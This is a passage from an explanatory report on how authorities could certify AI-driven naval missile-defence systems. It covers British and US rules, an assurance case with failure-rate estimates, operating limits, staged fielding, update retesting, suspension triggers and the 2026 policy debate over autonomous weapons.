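### Britain's rules and the legal review

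Britain's main rule is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI issued in November 2024. It covers all military AI, from office software to weapons, and requires more scrutiny where the risks are greater. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its AI. British weapons also need a safety case under older defence standards, so a British certifier starts with more structured evidence than Directive 3000.09 requires.

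Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party, and Wood and Hamilton note that the United States, which is not, has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

The legal review overlaps with certification because a weapon that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians is unlawful. But a lawyer can reasonably find that a ship's missile system has lawful uses without knowing whether it would misclassify one airliner in a thousand or one in a million. Article 36 also lets each state choose its own review method and does not require it to publish the result. A certifier should treat a favourable legal review as necessary, but as weak evidence of a low failure rate.

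### Whether any rule sets a failure rate

None of these rules sets a maximum rate of wrongful engagements. Directive 3000.09 requires developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. It assigns the under secretary for research to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not specify any.

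Military Standard 882E, a general safety standard that the directive cites, comes closest to setting a number. An appendix gives example probabilities for sorting hazards, with "improbable" meaning less than one in a million. These categories help officials decide which risks need attention and who must accept them. Software failure probabilities are hard to estimate, so for software the standard relies largely on how much control the software has over a hazard. The more control it has, the more thoroughly developers must analyse and test it.

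The authority can set a tolerable rate for each system and keep it secret, provided that it sets the rate before seeing the test results. This addresses both of the reasonable arguments for leaving the number out, which are that the tolerable rate depends on what the system protects and that an enemy could learn something from a published limit about how the system behaves.

### An assurance case for a ship

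An assurance case is a written safety argument. It divides one main claim into smaller claims that together would make it true, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. A reader can then see which claim has the least support.

Suppose a navy wants to use a new missile defence system in automatic mode on a frigate. The main safety claim is that the ship will wrongly engage fewer than 2.4 of every million friendly or civil sorties that pass it, the example rate used earlier. A separate claim covers the system's ability to stop missiles.

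| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| A. The system stops single missiles | 12 hits in 12 live firings | A hit rate of at least 78% |
| B. It does not take aircraft that answer IFF for missiles | 60,000 recorded sorties with no error | An error rate of up to 50 per million |
| C. It does not take silent aircraft for missiles | 600 flights with transponders off and no error | An error rate of up to 5,000 per million |
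| D. At most one aircraft in 100 appears silent | Maintenance records for aircraft transponders | The condition of the aircraft, but not of the ship's equipment |
| E. The crew stops wrong engagements in time | 45 of 50 planted errors caught in automatic mode | A catch rate of at least 78% |

If claim D is true, B and C together allow about 100 errors per million sorties, half of them from the rare silent aircraft. The crew reduces that to about 22 per million, which is still nine times the tolerable rate, although each piece of evidence looked good by itself. This estimate assumes that the crew adds no errors of its own and that the trials were independent.

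Claim D is the weakest of the claims. If the ship's own IFF equipment failed, as the USS Gettysburg's did, every aircraft would appear silent, and the limit would rise from 22 to about 1,100 per million. Even accurate maintenance records wouldn't show this failure, because they cover equipment on the aircraft. Another thousand live firings wouldn't make claim D more certain, since they test only claim A.

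An assurance case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. To guard against this, someone outside the programme should get time and money to look for flaws in the argument, and the case should list any unanswered objections.

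### Limits in place of evidence

When the evidence does not support the whole claim, a certifier can approve a narrower use. Suppose the frigate may fire automatically only at objects that are low, fast and heading towards it inside a set zone. Suppose also that 100 of the 60,000 recorded sorties met those conditions at some point. The navy could say, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than one sortie in 500 would meet them.

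If the system never fires automatically outside those conditions, the tolerable error rate inside them is 500 times higher, at 1.2 per 1,000. By the rule of three, testers need 2,500 flights without an error instead of 1.2 million. Those flights must be low, fast and inbound, because the aircraft that meet the conditions are the ones that look most like missiles. The one-in-500 figure comes from peacetime traffic, and more pilots may fly home low and fast in war.

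Each kind of limit has its own cost.

| Limit | Evidence it can replace | Cost to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | How the system treats objects that resemble friendly aircraft | Slower missiles and drones must wait for a person |
| Zones | How it behaves near airways and air bases | Attackers can come through the gap, or friendly aircraft must fly longer routes |
| Hours | How it behaves in heavy traffic or after a long time running | An enemy can attack during the gaps |
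| Working IFF and data links | How it behaves when identification fails | Jamming can force the ship out of automatic mode |
| Human authorisation | A very low error rate for the computer alone | The crew loses seconds and may reject real threats |
| Independent blocking software | Some of the trust placed in learned software | It will block some shots at real missiles |

Directive 3000.09 already requires some of this. A system must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator.

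Allowing automatic mode only during hours when no airliner is due is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because flights can run late. Iran Air Flight 655 was 27 minutes late when USS Vincennes shot it down in 1988. A limit on how long the computer runs before a restart is easier to enforce, and would have helped at Dhahran in 1991, where a Patriot battery's timing error grew the longer the system ran.

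Waiting for human authorisation weakens a ship's defence much more against fast missiles than against slow ones. A radar 20 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 900 metres per second, the missile arrives in 31 seconds. If each shot takes 15 seconds, including checking the result, and has an 80 per cent chance of success, the ship can fire twice and has a 96 per cent chance of stopping the missile. If the crew needs 10 seconds to authorise the first shot, the ship can fire only once, and its chance of stopping the missile falls to 80 per cent. A missile at 300 metres per second takes 93 seconds to arrive, which allows five shots even after the delay.

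Automatic mode is therefore most valuable against very fast objects. When an object is slower, as most friendly aircraft are, the ship can usually wait for a person to decide. But the example treats shots as independent and covers only one missile at a time. A large raid of slow drones could still overwhelm a crew that has to approve every shot.

A limit based on IFF health needs a direct test of the ship's equipment. The ship can regularly query friendly aircraft whose positions it already knows, and leave automatic mode if too few valid replies come back. This would probably have caught the Gettysburg's fault before the jets returned. But an enemy who learns the rule could jam the replies just before an attack, so the crew has to practise fighting in semi-automatic mode.

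Blocking software is a separate program that can stop an engagement but cannot start one. It should follow a few rules that a person can read, such as a ban on firing automatically at an object descending towards a friendly air base. That rule could have saved the Tornado in 2003, but blocking software might not have saved Lieutenant White's F/A-18. A program that receives the same ghost track as the classifier may allow the same shot unless it also has data from a different kind of sensor.

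Every limit also adds a claim that needs evidence. If approval depends on friendly pilots staying out of a zone, somebody must count how often they enter it, including when their aircraft are damaged or short of fuel.

### Fielding in stages

Staged fielding lets a navy collect evidence before it gives the system more freedom. In the first stage, the system receives live data but has no firing authority. It records what it would have done while the crew fights with the existing equipment. Ten ships that each track 300 friendly or civil sorties a day would record 1.2 million sorties in 400 days, though these would count as far fewer independent trials.

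The records must include the raw radar data, the IFF replies, the software version and the time of each decision. Investigators compare the tracks with flight plans and data from other sensors to establish what each object was. They should investigate every case where the system would have fired and the crew held back, and a random sample of cases where both agreed, because both could be wrong.

This stage provides good evidence about false alarms but much less about how well the system defends against missiles. Few missiles will arrive, and when one does, the crew may destroy it before the new system would have acted. The records also cannot show how an enemy would have responded to the system's choices. Learned software may behave differently once the launchers are loaded.

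In the second stage, the system makes recommendations and a person authorises each shot. The navy can then measure how the crew responds to real recommendations. The third stage allows automatic fire under the narrowest limits, for instance only at very fast, low objects far from any airway. The authority should write down in advance what evidence would justify each later relaxation of these limits. Otherwise a year without incidents may be mistaken for proof of safety when the system has hardly faced a difficult case.

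### Updates and withdrawal of approval

Directive 3000.09 requires testing after any change to the software to check that critical safety features still work. It also requires that developers be able to reprogram AI quickly with new data. Wood and Hamilton write that these aims conflict because testing a retrained model can take longer than developing the next one, and because a small change in the training data can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

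The navy can shorten the retest by replaying every recorded track through the old and new versions and examining each decision that changed. If none changed in two million independent passes, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of 1.5 changes per million passes on traffic of that kind. The replay will miss faults that appear only in new surroundings, so the navy still needs fresh trials in conditions that the update affects. If an update is too urgent to wait for these trials, the ship can install it and stay in semi-automatic mode until they are complete.

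The authority should also decide beforehand which events will suspend its approval. At the tolerable rate of 2.4 wrongful engagements per million sorties, a campaign of 41,000 sorties has about a 9 per cent chance of producing at least one and less than a 0.5 per cent chance of producing at least two. A first wrongful engagement would therefore be a good reason to suspend automatic mode and investigate, and a second would be strong evidence that the safety claim was false.

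It is better to act on earlier signs. Suppose the assurance case is based on one friendly aircraft in 100 appearing silent, and a ship tracks 200 friendly sorties a day. About two aircraft a day should then appear silent. If these cases are independent, eight or more would occur on only about one day in 900, so the ship should leave automatic mode the same day if the count reaches eight. Other useful triggers include tracks that change from missile to aircraft, data-link failures, a rise in crew overrides, and any use outside the approved conditions.

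Anyone on watch should be able to take the ship out of automatic mode, but only the approving authority should be able to restore that mode after a suspension. According to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026), NSPM-11 bars AI companies from disabling models that the government has deployed, so the company that supplies the software may be unable to switch it off. This restriction is sound, because a ship under attack should not lose its defences through a decision at the company's headquarters. But the contract should oblige the company to report immediately any fault it finds, and the navy must be able to switch the function off itself.

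### Speed, certification first, or a ban

Hegseth's Pentagon has made speed its priority. In October 2026 he issued a directive to speed up counter-drone work, and a spokesperson for the task force responsible said it would not accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version followed in November, aimed at the long approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The Pentagon also plans a new command for autonomous warfare, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

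The case for fielding a system early is strong when missiles are already arriving. Suppose a new system would let through 10 per cent of missiles instead of the present 20 per cent, that 40 arrive during a year of further testing, and that each one that gets through kills five people. Waiting would lead to about 20 more deaths. If early fielding risked shooting down one airliner with 290 people aboard, expected deaths would be the same either way if that risk were about 7 per cent. In a year with no attacks, waiting would cause no extra deaths, so even a small risk to airliners would be hard to justify.

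These numbers are invented, but the comparison is useful because both sides must state what they expect. However, it includes only two choices, and a force could often get much of the benefit by fielding the system early in semi-automatic mode, or in automatic mode under narrow limits.

Supporters of certification before purchase worry that, once the money is spent, officials will approve a system first and fix it later, as Hawley saw with Patriot's revised software. A buyer that waits for the evidence can still refuse the system or demand a redesign. But some evidence comes only from use with ordinary crews, and a company cannot easily supply that before anyone has bought its product. Buying a few systems for trials, with the main order depending on the results, would solve most of this problem.

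Wood and Hamilton propose starting the review earlier. Legal and operational advisers would work inside defence companies during development, at each company's discretion, to find faults before the design is finished. That should save time, but an adviser who has helped shape a design for two years will find it hard to judge it impartially, so a different person should make the final decision.

Congress has mostly focused on human control. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A requirement like Kelly's would settle who is responsible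 for a shot, but it would not replace tests of the crew.

Testing alone cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates, and an enemy will look for conditions that nobody tested, so campaigners for a ban are partly right that no amount of testing would be enough. But both problems also apply to human crews, and the crew of the Vincennes killed 290 people even though the ship's computer had the right data. The limits of testing therefore support a ban only if the system is more dangerous than the realistic alternative, or if nobody can limit its use enough to find out whether it is.

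Many campaigners also have moral objections that test results could not answer. They hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, and that nobody can hold it responsible afterwards. These objections apply most directly to weapons that target people and least to a ship's defence against missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a similar distinction. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. For other autonomous weapons, it has called for limits on their targets and on how long and where they operate, along with rules for supervising them.

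States made little progress on such rules in 2026. They met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to discuss a possible basis for an agreement on autonomous weapons (Travers, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, 2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries involved agreed to keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the text, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. States also do not share a definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Certifiers will have to rely on national rules for at least the next two years.

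Some AI developers have set limits on the use of their own models in autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons and that the company would not knowingly supply a product for them, though he said they might one day prove critical to national defence. OpenAI, which reached an agreement with the Pentagon days later, said that its technology was not to be used to direct autonomous weapons.

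Amodei's statement deserves some weight because it put government business at risk, and Anthropic's later reports of its models breaking into real computer systems are consistent with it. But the statement concerns large general-purpose models, and a small program that classifies radar tracks may be much more or much less reliable. Neither company gave a failure rate for choosing targets. If a contractor proposes to put a general-purpose model anywhere in the chain that leads to a shot, the certifier should ask the model's developer whether it supports that use, and require test results for the exact version and task.
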